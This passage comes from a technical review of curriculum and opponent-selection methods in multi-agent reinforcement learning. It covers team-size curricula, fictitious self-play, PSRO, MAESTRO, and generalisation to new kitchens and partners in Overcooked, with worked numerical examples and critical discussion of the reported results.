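where z falls from 1 to 0. When z is 0.75, for example, three quarters of the tasks still use the smaller team. In two games where agents had to cover landmarks, one directly and one by pushing balls onto them, an abrupt switch to twice the number of agents caused a large drop in performance. The gradual switch avoided most of this drop and led to better final results.

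For each team size, the method also increases the difficulty of the tasks. It classes tasks by success rate as solved, active or unsolved, and begins with easy ones, such as those where every landmark has an agent nearby. When the student solves an active task, the method creates new tasks by moving the agents and landmarks to positions unlike those in tasks already solved, and discards any that are physically impossible. When Chen and colleagues created new tasks from active tasks instead of newly solved ones, too many were unsolvable and training failed.

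With 100 agents, this method covered 98% of the landmarks on average, even though the agents earned a positive reward only when they covered all of them. An earlier method covered 89% with more frequent rewards. Chen and colleagues also trained teams on a version of the hide-and-seek test in which agents lock boxes and return to their starting points. The teams succeeded about 97% of the time, both with two agents and two boxes and with four of each. No other method exceeded 5% in the smaller version. When the curriculum had to increase both numbers, adding agents before boxes worked much better than the reverse.

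The method saves computation by never retesting solved tasks. Chen and colleagues note that this requires the range of tasks the student can solve to grow steadily, a condition that holds only in fully cooperative games. An opponent that is still learning could make a solved task difficult again, just as it can make PLR's stored scores wrong.

Both of these curricula increase team size in a fixed order. *Towards Skilled Population Curriculum for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead chooses tasks with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options based on the current situation and learns from the results. The bandit bases its choices on information about the students' policies. The students have a set of reusable skills and a communication system that works with any number of agents, so the team can change size without losing what it has learnt.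 The paper also analyses how the students' changing policies affect the bandit's choices.

### Robot teams that change during an episode

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) combine these kinds of variation in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*. They trained robots to catch moving targets among obstacles. The targets move at 0.6 metres per second and the pursuers at only 0.3, so the pursuers have to cooperate to corner them. In the full version of the problem, the obstacles and partners are unfamiliar, and pursuers may join or leave during an episode.

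The HOLA algorithm first trains a varied population of partners. It then adds new agents in generations and records the average return of groups of different sizes across several environments. It uses these returns to estimate how much each agent contributes to the groups it joins. While a new agent trains, the algorithm draws environments and team sizes from set distributions but chooses each partner with a probability inversely proportional to that partner's contribution. For example, three partners with contributions of 10, 20 and 40 would have probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. Training continues until the new agent is among the partners with whom the others get their best results.

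This rule can favour partners that never help, as can choosing the partner with the lowest return. The initial training offers some protection because it rewards all partners for doing the task. When Li and colleagues weighted partners by their average reward instead of estimating their contributions, success rates fell and collisions increased.

The first tests used a fixed team of three drones chasing two targets. With unfamiliar partners, HOLA succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 72% for the next best method, which also trains with a population of partners. When the obstacle layouts were new as well, HOLA's success rate fell to 44%. A version of population-based training reached 42.67%, only two fewer successes in 150 trials. Agents had trained for these tests only in fixed layouts with five obstacles, so their curriculum gave them little practice adapting to new ones.

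In further tests, the team could change during an episode. The table shows approximate capture rates for drones and exact ones for four-legged robots.

| Robots and method | Familiar layouts, one obstacle | New layouts, three obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, HOLA | 73% | 85% |
| Drones, self-play | 60% | 73% |
| Four-legged robots, HOLA | 57.2% | 62.6% |

HOLA had the highest capture rate in all four conditions. With drones in new layouts, it also had fewer collisions than self-play (about 14% against 24%). With four-legged robots in new layouts, MAPPO, a standard method for training a fixed team together, had slightly fewer collisions than HOLA (31.8% against 33.0%) but caught fewer targets.

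Most methods did better in the new layouts than in the familiar ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra obstacles, which give pursuers more places to corner a target. The new layouts were therefore probably easier, so the higher scores are weak evidence of how well the robots would cope with a harder environment. The fixed-team and changing-team tests also used different numbers of obstacles, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of changing the team.

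Li and colleagues also ran the policies on physical drones and four-legged robots without further training. They have so far tested HOLA only on pursuit and regard larger teams and longer tasks as unsolved problems.

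## Choosing opponents and environments together in competitive games

A teacher that chooses both the opponent and the level builds on methods for choosing opponents in one fixed level. These methods keep frozen copies of the student and differ mainly in how often the student plays against each copy.

### Fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play chooses each stored copy as the opponent with equal probability. It is based on fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which a player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of its earlier strategies and adds that response to the store. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock adds paper, then adds paper again because paper beats rock and draws with itself. Paper's share of the store grows until scissors becomes the better reply. Over time, the three shares slowly approach a third each.

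*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes the guarantee in terms of exploitability, which is the average return of a worst-case opponent that plays each side half the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average strategy approaches zero as the store grows. Playing the average strategy means drawing one stored strategy at random before each game and using it for the whole game. The newest strategy has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it is always a single move, which loses to another move.

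Each addition also requires computing a full best response, which with neural networks means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Samvelyan and colleagues avoid this in their version by training one student continuously and saving a copy at intervals. However, they test the newest policy instead of the average, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

As the student improves, it beats most of its old copies almost every time and learns little from those games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, addressed this problem when they trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Under their prioritised fictitious self-play, agent A meets stored opponent B with probability

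P(B) = f(Pr[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(Pr[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all stored opponents C. The weighting function f determines which opponents get priority. Vinyals and colleagues used two:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p and f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first formula favours opponents that usually beat the agent, and a larger power p makes this effect stronger. The second favours opponents of about equal strength and is the same as the learnability formula, with the win rate as the success rate. The table compares both formulas with uniform sampling for four opponents and p = 2.

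| Student's win rate against the opponent | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| f_hard | 0% | 4% | 27% | 69% |
| f_var | 0% | 28% | 44% | 28% |

AlphaStar's main agents used f_hard by default, because a high average win rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 899 stored policies but always loses to one other. Uniform sampling selects that opponent once in 900 games on average, while f_hard selects it in about 31% of games. f_var would never select it, because the agent never beats it. Vinyals and colleagues used f_var for struggling agents, which would otherwise waste games against opponents far too strong for them.

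They also trained "exploiters", agents meant to find weaknesses in the others, and added frozen copies of them to the store. The main agents still spent 35% of their games in self-play. In a smaller experiment, self-play alone produced highly rated agents, but they forgot more, as measured by their lowest win rate against past versions.

Both functions give a weight of 0 to an opponent the student always beats. If the student wins its first few games against a copy, it might never meet that copy again, even if it later forgets how to win. Samvelyan and colleagues add a small constant to prevent this. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) combines f_var with a 10% share of uniform sampling. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the team-game agents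 played 80% of games against their latest version and 20% against older ones, and each old version became less likely to be chosen again whenever the current agents beat it.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, placed such rules in a common framework called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

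1. The store begins with a policy that acts at random.
2. A "meta-strategy solver" assigns a probability to each stored policy.
3. A new policy trains against opponents drawn with these probabilities, until it approximates a best response.
4. The new policy joins the store and plays the others. The results extend a table of average payoffs, from which the solver calculates the next probabilities.

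Different solvers turn PSRO into different methods:

| Opponent used for training | Method |
|---|---|
| The policy still in training | Independent learning |
| The latest stored policy | Iterated best response |
| All stored policies with equal probability | Fictitious play |
| A Nash equilibrium of the stored policies, with two players | Double oracle |

In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle finishes much sooner than fictitious play. If it starts with rock, it adds paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three moves plays each move a third of the time. No strategy can beat that mix on average, so double oracle stops.

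In larger games, however, an equilibrium may assign no probability to many stored policies, so a new policy gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give each of the K + 1 policies a probability of at least γ/(K + 1), where γ sets the amount of exploration. Another difficulty is that the payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 1,000 for three.

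### When self-play does as well

More elaborate ways of choosing opponents do not always produce stronger agents. Rudolph and colleagues carried out 7,000 training runs in five games with hidden information, such as liar's dice and a version of tic-tac-toe with concealed moves. They could calculate exploitability exactly, even though the games are large for this kind of test, with millions of situations that a player can face. Neither PSRO nor a neural version of fictitious self-play outperformed PPO and two similar methods trained by self-play. The successful settings used a larger entropy bonus (a reward for keeping actions random) than is common with a single agent. In rock-paper-scissors, such a bonus pulls the policy towards playing each move equally often, so it can reduce cycling without stored opponents.

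Rudolph and colleagues tested only one version of PSRO and one of fictitious self-play, and stopped training after 10 million steps. Four of their five games were also fairly similar to each other. The results therefore show that self-play should be tuned carefully when it is used as a baseline, but they don't show that stored opponents are useless.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in the card game Big 2, PPO agents trained against their current policy won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, while those trained against saved older copies of themselves won 40.6%. The paper suggests that older copies weaken the pressure to improve. But the tests used only scripted opponents, so they could not show whether an agent had forgotten how to beat its earlier versions.

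McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, measured both strength and exploitability in a simple fighting game. Agents trained by prioritised fictitious self-play earned positive returns against agents from all three other methods. But they were not significantly harder to exploit than ordinary PPO agents when new opponents were trained specifically to beat each finished agent. The study tuned the methods only lightly, and a trained exploiter can miss weaknesses. Even so, doing well against other trained agents is clearly different from withstanding an opponent trained to exploit a particular agent.

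When levels vary too, freezing the opponents also lets the teacher score a level against an opponent whose behaviour stays the same.

### MAESTRO

Samvelyan and colleagues' method, Multi-Agent Environment Design Strategist for Open-Ended Learning (MAESTRO), combines a population of frozen copies with Prioritised Level Replay. Each copy has its own list of up to 1,000 levels in which the student had high estimated regret against it. In the game with three co-players and four levels, this lets a teacher find the hardest pair even though neither the level nor the co-player is the hardest on average. With **B** for the population and L(π′) for the levels stored for co-player π′, the preferred co-player is

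arg max over π′ in **B** of [ max over θ in L(π′) of Regret(θ, π′) ]

This is the frozen copy whose list contains the highest single regret. Every other copy has a probability of λ/N, where N is the size of the population, and the preferred copy gets the rest:

1 − λ(N − 1)/N

With five copies and λ = 0.1, the value used in both sets of experiments, the preferred copy has a 92% chance of being selected and each of the others has a 2% chance. This 2% minimum matters most for a newly added copy, which has no scored levels yet.

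Each episode then proceeds as follows:

1. MAESTRO draws a co-player with these probabilities.
2. It decides at random whether to replay a stored level. The experiments set this probability to 0.5.
3. For a replay, it draws a level from that co-player's list, favouring high regret and levels it has not replayed recently. The student plays the level and learns from it.
4. Otherwise, a generator supplies a random level. The student plays it against the same co-player, but only so that MAESTRO can score it.
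5. MAESTRO estimates the regret and updates the co-player's list.

After many episodes, MAESTRO adds a frozen copy of the student to the population, with an empty list of environments. Only one policy trains at a time, so MAESTRO uses less compute than methods that train several students in parallel.

The separate lists also remove Maximum Monte Carlo's problem with changing opponents, because the student's highest past return in a level always comes from a game against the same frozen policy.

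On a single fixed level, MAESTRO becomes a form of prioritised fictitious self-play that uses regret instead of win rates. The win-rate-based function f_hard gives an unbeatable opponent the largest weight, even when the student already earns the best possible return against it and so has a true regret of 0.

### One iteration with numbers

Suppose the population has three copies, A, B and C, and each list holds at most three levels. The table gives made-up values for the student's estimated regret.

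| Co-player | Open field | Pillars | Maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

A has the highest average, but B has the highest single value, so MAESTRO is most likely to choose B. With λ = 0.1, it chooses B with probability 93.3% and A and C with probability 3.3% each. Suppose MAESTRO draws B and replays a level. If we weight the levels 1, 1/2 and 1/3 in order of regret and ignore how recently each was replayed, the maze has a 55% chance of being chosen. The student then plays against B in the maze and learns from the game.

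Suppose the new estimate for this pair is 0.45. The highest regret in the table is now 0.5, for A in the open field, so A becomes the preferred co-player for the next episode. The opponent therefore changes with the student's progress rather than on a fixed schedule.

If MAESTRO had not replayed a level, the generator might have supplied one with a long corridor. The student would have played B there without updating its policy. If the estimated regret had been 0.3, the corridor would have replaced the open field, the lowest-scoring level in B's full list. The student could then train on the corridor in a later episode.

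### What the theorem covers

Samvelyan and colleagues show that if training reached an equilibrium, the student could not improve its average return across the levels and co-players the teacher chooses, and the teacher could not find pairs of level and co-player with higher regret. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games and assumes that the co-player knows the level from the start, while the student has only its usual observations.

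Under the theorem's conditions, the student and the co-players are in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium over the levels that the teacher chooses, so neither side could do better on average by changing its policy, given what it knows. A corollary is that when both players see the full state, the co-player's knowledge gives it no advantage, and the student plays a Nash equilibrium in each level that the teacher still uses.

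The proof also requires the co-player to be a best response to the student in each level. Samvelyan and colleagues justify this by assuming that co-players have evolved to perform as well as possible against the student. But MAESTRO's co-players are frozen copies that it selects by regret, and the opponent that causes the most regret need not be the strongest. For example, the table below gives the student's return in an invented zero-sum game with only one level.

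| Student's choice | Alert opponent | Careless opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 0 | 0 |
| Charge | −1 | 10 |

Holding has a regret of 10 against the careless opponent, and charging has a regret of 1 against the alert one. The student minimises its largest regret by charging with probability 10/11, which gives a regret of about 0.91 against either opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, however, the student always holds, because an opponent that tries to win will usually be alert. Choosing opponents by regret can therefore lead to a minimax-regret policy that is not a Nash equilibrium.

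Samvelyan and colleagues do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium. An equilibrium would require the teacher to choose from all possible co-players using the true regret, but MAESTRO's teacher chooses only from past versions of one student and uses an estimate of the regret.

### Tests on unseen levels

The experiments used two games. In LaserTag, an agent sees a 5 × 5 area in front of it and earns 1 point for hitting its opponent, who loses 1 point. In MultiCarRacing, the first car to reach a piece of track earns twice as much as the second. Agents see only part of the state in both games, so the corollary doesn't apply to either. The racing game is also not strictly zero-sum, since both cars can earn points for the same piece of track.

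| | LaserTag | MultiCarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Random grids from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, up to half walls | Random closed tracks |
| Test levels | 13 designed by people | 21 Formula One circuits |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |
| Policy updates per run | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| Test episodes for each pair of methods | 6,500 | 2,625 |

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six baselines. Each baseline combined a way to choose levels (domain randomisation or robust PLR) with a way to choose opponents (self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritised fictitious self-play). Agents trained with different methods then played each other on the test levels.

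In LaserTag, the self-play methods led at first because they updated their policies more often. MAESTRO soon overtook them and finished with the highest average return against the other methods. In the racing game, it beat each baseline across all tracks combined and spent less time on the grass. PLR did better than domain randomisation in this game, so selecting levels helped even without matching them to opponents.

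Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether the rule for choosing co-players mattered. One variant of MAESTRO chose them with equal probability, and another chose them by win rate, as in prioritised fictitious self-play. The original learnt faster and produced more robust agents than either variant. Both variants kept a separate list of levels for each co-player, so the test does not measure how much those lists contribute.

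MAESTRO's agents were also compared with specialists, each trained on only one test level for the same number of updates. MAESTRO's agents had never seen the test levels, but they beat the specialists on average across four LaserTag levels and three racing circuits. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to better transfer to unfamiliar opponents, but the comparison cannot separate the benefit of varied levels from that of varied opponents.

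In LaserTag, MAESTRO and PLR both came to select levels with dense walls, but MAESTRO shifted more strongly towards small grids as opponents improved. In the racing game, MAESTRO moved towards tracks with less pronounced bends, which may leave more places to compete for position.

### Limits of the comparison

All six baselines came from the same family as MAESTRO and used the same learning algorithm. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but the results give only relative strength among seven closely related methods. Samvelyan and colleagues did not train new opponents to exploit the finished agents, the test that changed the picture in the fighting game. (Samvelyan later searched for failures in trained football agents.)

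The self-play baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. Samvelyan and colleagues trained all methods without an entropy bonus, after trying only small bonuses in LaserTag. Rudolph and colleagues' results suggest that a larger bonus can make self-play agents much harder to exploit, although their games did not have varying levels. Comparing MAESTRO with a well-tuned self-play agent combined with PLR would show whether its advantage comes only from matching levels to opponents or partly from reducing cycles, which an entropy bonus could also do.

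MAESTRO trains one student for two-player games. With more players, the teacher would have to choose groups of co-players, and keeping a separate list for every group would quickly become impractical. The co-players are also all earlier versions of the same student, so the population may lack strategies that this student never discovers. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest training several different policies together, but that would reduce the savings in computation.

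### Later work

No one seems to have independently repeated the MAESTRO tournaments, but Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) released *Syllabus*, software that can combine a curriculum over opponents with one over levels. In their experiments, popular curricula over levels were far less effective in environments other than those they were developed in, including the complex games NetHack and Neural MMO, so such methods may not transfer well.

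Much recent work still chooses opponents and levels separately. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* selects stored opponents according to win rates, but draws one of three maps with fixed probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a hand-designed schedule for racing drones. At first, opponents are invisible and cannot collide with the student, and the gates are twice their normal size. Later, the opponents become visible and solid, and the gates shrink to normal size. This schedule needs no estimate of regret, but the designers have to know in advance which order will help.

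*COvolve* treats the level designer as the opponent. Language models write both the environments and the policies, and a table records how every policy performs in every environment. As in double oracle, the method calculates a Nash equilibrium from this table and uses the resulting mixture of policies instead of only the latest one. Its final tests used standard environments that were substantially simpler than the ones it had generated, so they provide little evidence of how well the policies perform in harder ones.

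In some games, a designer can calculate a strong opponent instead of training one. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) studies pursuit games on graphs and tests its agents against opponents computed by dynamic programming. In one example on a map not used in training, the trained pursuers caught the computed evader, while pursuers that always took the shortest path got stuck in a loop. Computed opponents are a better benchmark than past copies of the agent being trained, but calculating them becomes impractical in large games.

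You and colleagues, who adapted MAESTRO's frozen population for cooperative games, name the limited diversity of that population as a problem for future work.

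## Training cooperative agents across many environments

Researchers first applied curriculum methods designed for a single learning agent to cooperative games, but these methods performed poorly. In cooking games, choosing kitchen layouts at random worked better once every layout was solvable and training lasted longer, although researchers disagree about how broadly the resulting skill generalizes. More recent methods also vary the agent's partner.

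### Single-agent curricula in a shared kitchen

Ruhdorfer and colleagues designed the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge to test whether agents can cook in kitchens and with partners they did not encounter in training. The agents train only in generated kitchens. The test kitchens are the five classic Overcooked layouts and 32 others made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simpler layouts.

Domain randomisation, robust PLR, ACCEL and a version of PAIRED supplied the training kitchens. PAIRED's teacher places the walls, cooks, serving spots, onion piles, pots and dishes one at a time. The other three methods use a generator that places the same things at random, and ACCEL also edits kitchens by adding or removing walls and moving objects. Each kitchen has up to 15 walls and one or two of each object. Ruhdorfer and colleagues left out MAESTRO because its way of choosing opponents is hard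 to apply to cooperative games.

Each method trained agents for about 400 million steps, with five random seeds. The table gives their average return in the five classic layouts when both cooks use the same policy. The "mixture of experts" is a network that sends its input through several small subnetworks and combines their outputs.

| Training method | Standard network | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
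| Domain randomisation | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Robust PLR | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| ACCEL | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| PAIRED | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Trained directly on the test layouts | 204.4 | 216.8 |

A soup is worth 20 points, so agents trained with even the best of the four methods delivered less than one soup per episode on average. Agents trained on the test layouts delivered about eleven. The network was therefore capable of cooking in all five kitchens, but it did not learn to do so from training on generated kitchens.

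PLR had done better than PAIRED in mazes and car racing, but PAIRED did better in kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues attribute the reversal to the larger number of choices in a kitchen, where a designer has to place many objects in relation to each other. However, PAIRED's lead depends on the network, and with the standard one it did worse than domain randomisation. PAIRED also trained two students for 400 million steps each, so it used at least twice as much experience as the other methods.

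### Why the agents failed

Roughly a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were unsolvable, and many others required long, inefficient sequences of actions. Kitchens have more requirements than mazes, which need only a route to the goal. The cooks must be able to reach onions, a pot, dishes and a serving spot, or pass each other whatever one of them can't reach.

Unsolvable kitchens can't be the whole explanation, because PLR and ACCEL are supposed to filter them out, yet both did worse than domain randomisation, which keeps them all. The problem may be their scoring method, Maximum Monte Carlo, which gives low scores to impossible kitchens but also to hard ones where the pair has never delivered a soup. The teacher would then mostly replay kitchens that the pair can already manage. This is a guess, because neither method was tested with a different score.

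Ruhdorfer and colleagues also observed that the curricula drifted towards simple, open kitchens, where agents succeed early and seldom depend on each other. PAIRED's agents learned to cook in their training kitchens. In the test layouts, they earned most in Asymmetric Advantages (33), where each cook can work almost independently, and very little in Forced Coordination (3) and Counter Circuit (1). But they earned 29 in Coordination Ring, where the cooks must move around each other in a narrow loop, and only 9 in Cramped Room, so the need for cooperation doesn't fully explain the differences between layouts.

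The agents also performed unevenly across the 32 transformed layouts. Mirroring or rotating a kitchen leaves the best strategy the same apart from the directions of movement, so an agent that understood the task should do equally well in every version. PAIRED's average return ranged from 31.5 in medium-sized kitchens to 4.7 in one group of squeezed ones. Domain randomisation did better than PAIRED in the largest kitchens and in both squeezed groups. The agents had apparently learnt particular spatial patterns along with the recipe. They tended to do worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects.

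To test cooperation with new partners, Ruhdorfer and colleagues paired these agents with others trained on the classic layouts. The table gives average returns with one such group of partners. The first two rows show how much the partners could achieve with an almost useless teammate.

| Agent | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 21 | 5 | 0.4 |
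| Acts at random | 66 | 7 | 9 |
| PAIRED | 72 | 46 | 12 |
| Trained on the test layouts | 121 | 126 | 23 |

In Cramped Room and Counter Circuit, PAIRED's agents were barely more useful than a cook acting at random. The partner earned most of the return, and it could work better around a cook that kept moving than around one that stood still and might block its path. The last row shows that training on the test layouts was not enough either. In Counter Circuit, agents trained this way earned 142 with copies of themselves but only 23 with these partners.

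In later work on selecting partners and kitchens together, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) reported strong results on the Challenge. Sequence models, which are meant to adapt during play using the history of past episodes, have had less success. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these models often did worse than random baselines in unseen layouts of OvercookedV2.

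### The Dual Destination game

Jha and colleagues proposed that practice in many environments could also prepare an agent for new partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains a single policy by self-play and draws a new level for every episode. It does not use a population of partners or score levels to choose among them.

The first test of the idea was the Dual Destination game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a 5 × 5 grid, with two goal cells at equal distances from both. The agents lose 1 point at each time step and earn 3 points whenever they occupy different goals. They can therefore divide the goals in two equally good ways. Unlike the players in the game with two doors, each agent can see where the other is heading and change course.

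Self-play agents that train on only one arrangement of goals and starting positions settle on one way of splitting up, such as red going up and blue going down, and do badly with partners that learnt the opposite. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with self-play partners from separate runs, can teach it to go wherever its partner does not. But agents trained this way failed when the goals and starting positions changed.

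CEC agents trained with random starting positions and goals, but never on the original arrangement. When Jha and colleagues tested them on that arrangement with partners from other runs, they scored 0.931. An agent that responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955, or 191 out of a possible 200 points, because it would lose 3 points on the way to the goal and gain 2 in each of the remaining 97 steps. In 100 new arrangements, CEC agents scored 0.966.

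One plausible reason is that random arrangements are seldom symmetrical. Suppose red is 1 step from goal A and 4 from goal B, while blue is 3 steps from A and 2 from B. The agents need only 2 steps if red takes A, but 4 if red takes B. Agents trained in separate runs should all learn the quicker division because it earns more reward, which leaves less room for arbitrary conventions.

However, the two divisions are equally good in the original arrangement, so the agents must also have learnt to respond to what their partner does. Memory seems to matter for this, since agents without a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, never earned a positive return in training.

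The benefit shrank when there were more ways to coordinate. Jha and colleagues added a second pair of goals, so that agents could succeed by occupying either pair. They then tested agents with new partners in an arrangement that CEC had not trained on but the other two methods had. CEC scored 0.40, compared with 0.25 for fictitious co-play and 0.08 for self-play. Training on varied levels therefore reduced the problem of incompatible conventions but did not eliminate it.

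### Cross-Environment Cooperation in Overcooked

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues' generator builds each kitchen as follows:

1. It copies the walls of one of the five classic layouts and removes everything else.
2. It places a pot, an onion pile, a dish pile and a serving spot where at least one cook can reach them. It then adds a second set on any free wall tiles.
3. It places the cooks at random. In the two layouts that a counter divides, one cook goes on each side.
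4. Half the time, it turns the kitchen by 90 degrees. If the objects are in the same places as in a test kitchen, it starts again.

CEC agents trained for 3 billion steps in these kitchens. Jha and colleagues compared them with agents trained for just as long on a single classic layout, using ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random. They trained each kind of agent with six seeds.

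In cross-play on the five classic layouts, CEC scored about 131 on average, more than any of the three methods it was compared with, even though those had trained on these layouts. Fictitious co-play and E3T prepared agents for different partners but in only one kitchen, and those agents scored 0 in each of 100 other kitchens from the generator.

Jha and colleagues also trained copies of each CEC agent for another 100 million steps of self-play on one classic layout, adding only about 3% to their training. This raised their cross-play returns on that layout but lowered their average in the 100 other kitchens to about 42, significantly below that of the original agents.

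High cross-play returns can be misleading if every run learns the same convention. To check for this, Jha and colleagues also paired agents from different training methods. They treated the choice of method as a game in which methods with higher returns become more common. From most starting mixtures of methods, the population moved towards CEC or its fine-tuned version. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent had learnt to circulate clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two worked badly together, but a CEC agent could work with either.

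### Playing with people

Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. CEC delivered more soups with them than self-play or fictitious co-play did, but fewer than E3T, which, unlike CEC, had trained on these layouts.

The order was different when participants rated the agents. They found CEC more adaptable, more consistent, more enjoyable to play with and less frustrating than the other agents. The fine-tuned version's overall ratings were significantly higher than E3T's. CEC agents also collided with people least often.

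Jha and colleagues think the same behaviour explains both results. An agent that keeps out of a person's way and adapts to their plan is pleasant to work with, but delivers fewer soups if the plan is inefficient. That trade-off may be acceptable for an assistant, and a designer who looked only at the return would miss it.

### New objects or new walls?

Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained CEC agents and tested them in the 32 transformed layouts of their own Challenge. The CEC agents earned an average of 0.46, compared with 19.9 for PAIRED's agents and 13.1 for agents trained with domain randomisation. Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that CEC's generator in effect assumes access to the test, because it produces variations of the test layouts. Jha and colleagues point out that they held out the five classic layouts, and criticise the Challenge for including impossible kitchens in training.

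Both sides describe the generator correctly. It never reproduces a test kitchen exactly, but every kitchen it makes has the walls of a classic layout, as do the 100 held-out kitchens. Jha and colleagues' tests therefore show that CEC agents can cope with new object positions in a familiar floor plan. The score of 0.46 suggests that the agents can't yet cope with unfamiliar floor plans.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues call their retest preliminary, and their own best agents averaged just under one soup per episode in the same layouts. Neither group's agents could cook reliably in any new kitchen.

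The dispute also leaves open why random kitchens worked so much better for Jha and colleagues on the classic layouts. Their kitchens were all solvable and had the right walls, and training lasted more than seven times as long as in the Challenge. Changing one of these factors at a time could show how much each contributed.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the claim that varied environments help more than varied partners. Kang and colleagues trained CEC agents with the original code and ten seeds. The agents' average cross-play return in four of the classic layouts was about 132, close to the 131 that Jha and colleagues reported for all five. But fictitious co-play averaged 160 in the same four layouts, even though Kang and colleagues trained it for only 30 million steps and Jha and colleagues had used 3 billion. The ranking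 of the two methods on the classic layouts therefore seems to depend on how carefully fictitious co-play is set up. These results do not affect CEC's advantage in kitchens where the fictitious co-play agents never trained.

### When agents have to help each other

Molinghen and colleagues tested the value of varied levels in a different game. Several agents must reach exits on a grid crossed by coloured lasers. A beam kills any agent of another colour, but an agent of the same colour can block it so a teammate can pass safely behind. Agents earn a reward for each exit they reach but nothing for blocking a beam.

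Molinghen and colleagues used a logic solver to sort random levels into those that a team can finish without one agent helping another and those where every plan that succeeds within a time limit requires such help. They trained agents with five learning algorithms on different numbers of levels and tested the agents on new levels.

Training on more levels taught agents to find their own way out but hardly ever to help a teammate. When help from teammates was optional, increasing the number of training levels from 1 to 500 raised the average share of agents that reached an exit from 31% to 81%, and the whole team succeeded in up to 79% of attempts. When help was necessary, the share of agents reaching an exit never exceeded 29%, and the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts.

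A designer who measured only the average reward would have seen progress in both cases. Many agents can exit and collect their reward before the rest of the team gets stuck without a helper.

Results in Overcooked were less discouraging. In Kang and colleagues' tests, CEC agents earned an average of 81 with unfamiliar partners in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. But the agents had trained in many kitchens with the same dividing counter. Designers may therefore need to deliberately include levels that require help, though doing so was not enough in the laser game.

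### Adding varied partners

Jha and colleagues tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners by adding E3T's partly random partner to CEC. The average cross-play return in the classic layouts fell from 131 to 28. In the same number of training steps, the combined method reached only half of CEC's training reward. They suggested that handling the extra randomness would require larger networks and longer training.

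Zhang and colleagues later reported a combination that worked, which they called Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP). It first trains several CEC agents independently and saves a copy of each at an early, a middle and a late point in training. It then freezes these saved copies and trains a new student with them as partners, drawing a partner and a kitchen at random for each episode. They built the partner population from six agents and kept two more for testing.

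The student also has to predict what will happen next. A recurrent network summarises the episode so far as a list of numbers, z_t. From this summary and the student's own action a_t, another part of the network predicts the next state s_(t+1). With J for the student's expected return, training maximises

J − λ E[ −log p(s_(t+1) | z_t, a_t) ]

The second term penalizes the student for giving a low probability to the state that actually follows, and λ sets the term's weight. Suppose a pot holds one onion and the partner stands beside it holding another. To predict that the pot will soon hold two, the student has to anticipate the partner's action. The summary therefore needs to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen.

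Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP in a foraging game in which two agents must meet at the same one of two goals. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. CEC handled new goals but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it earned about half as much reward as CECP. In this game, training on varied levels alone had left the agents with incompatible conventions.

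The same was true in Overcooked. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some CEC partners tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In cross-play, CECP did better than CEC on the five classic layouts and on 100 other kitchens from Jha and colleagues' generator. It also did better than five methods trained separately on each classic layout.

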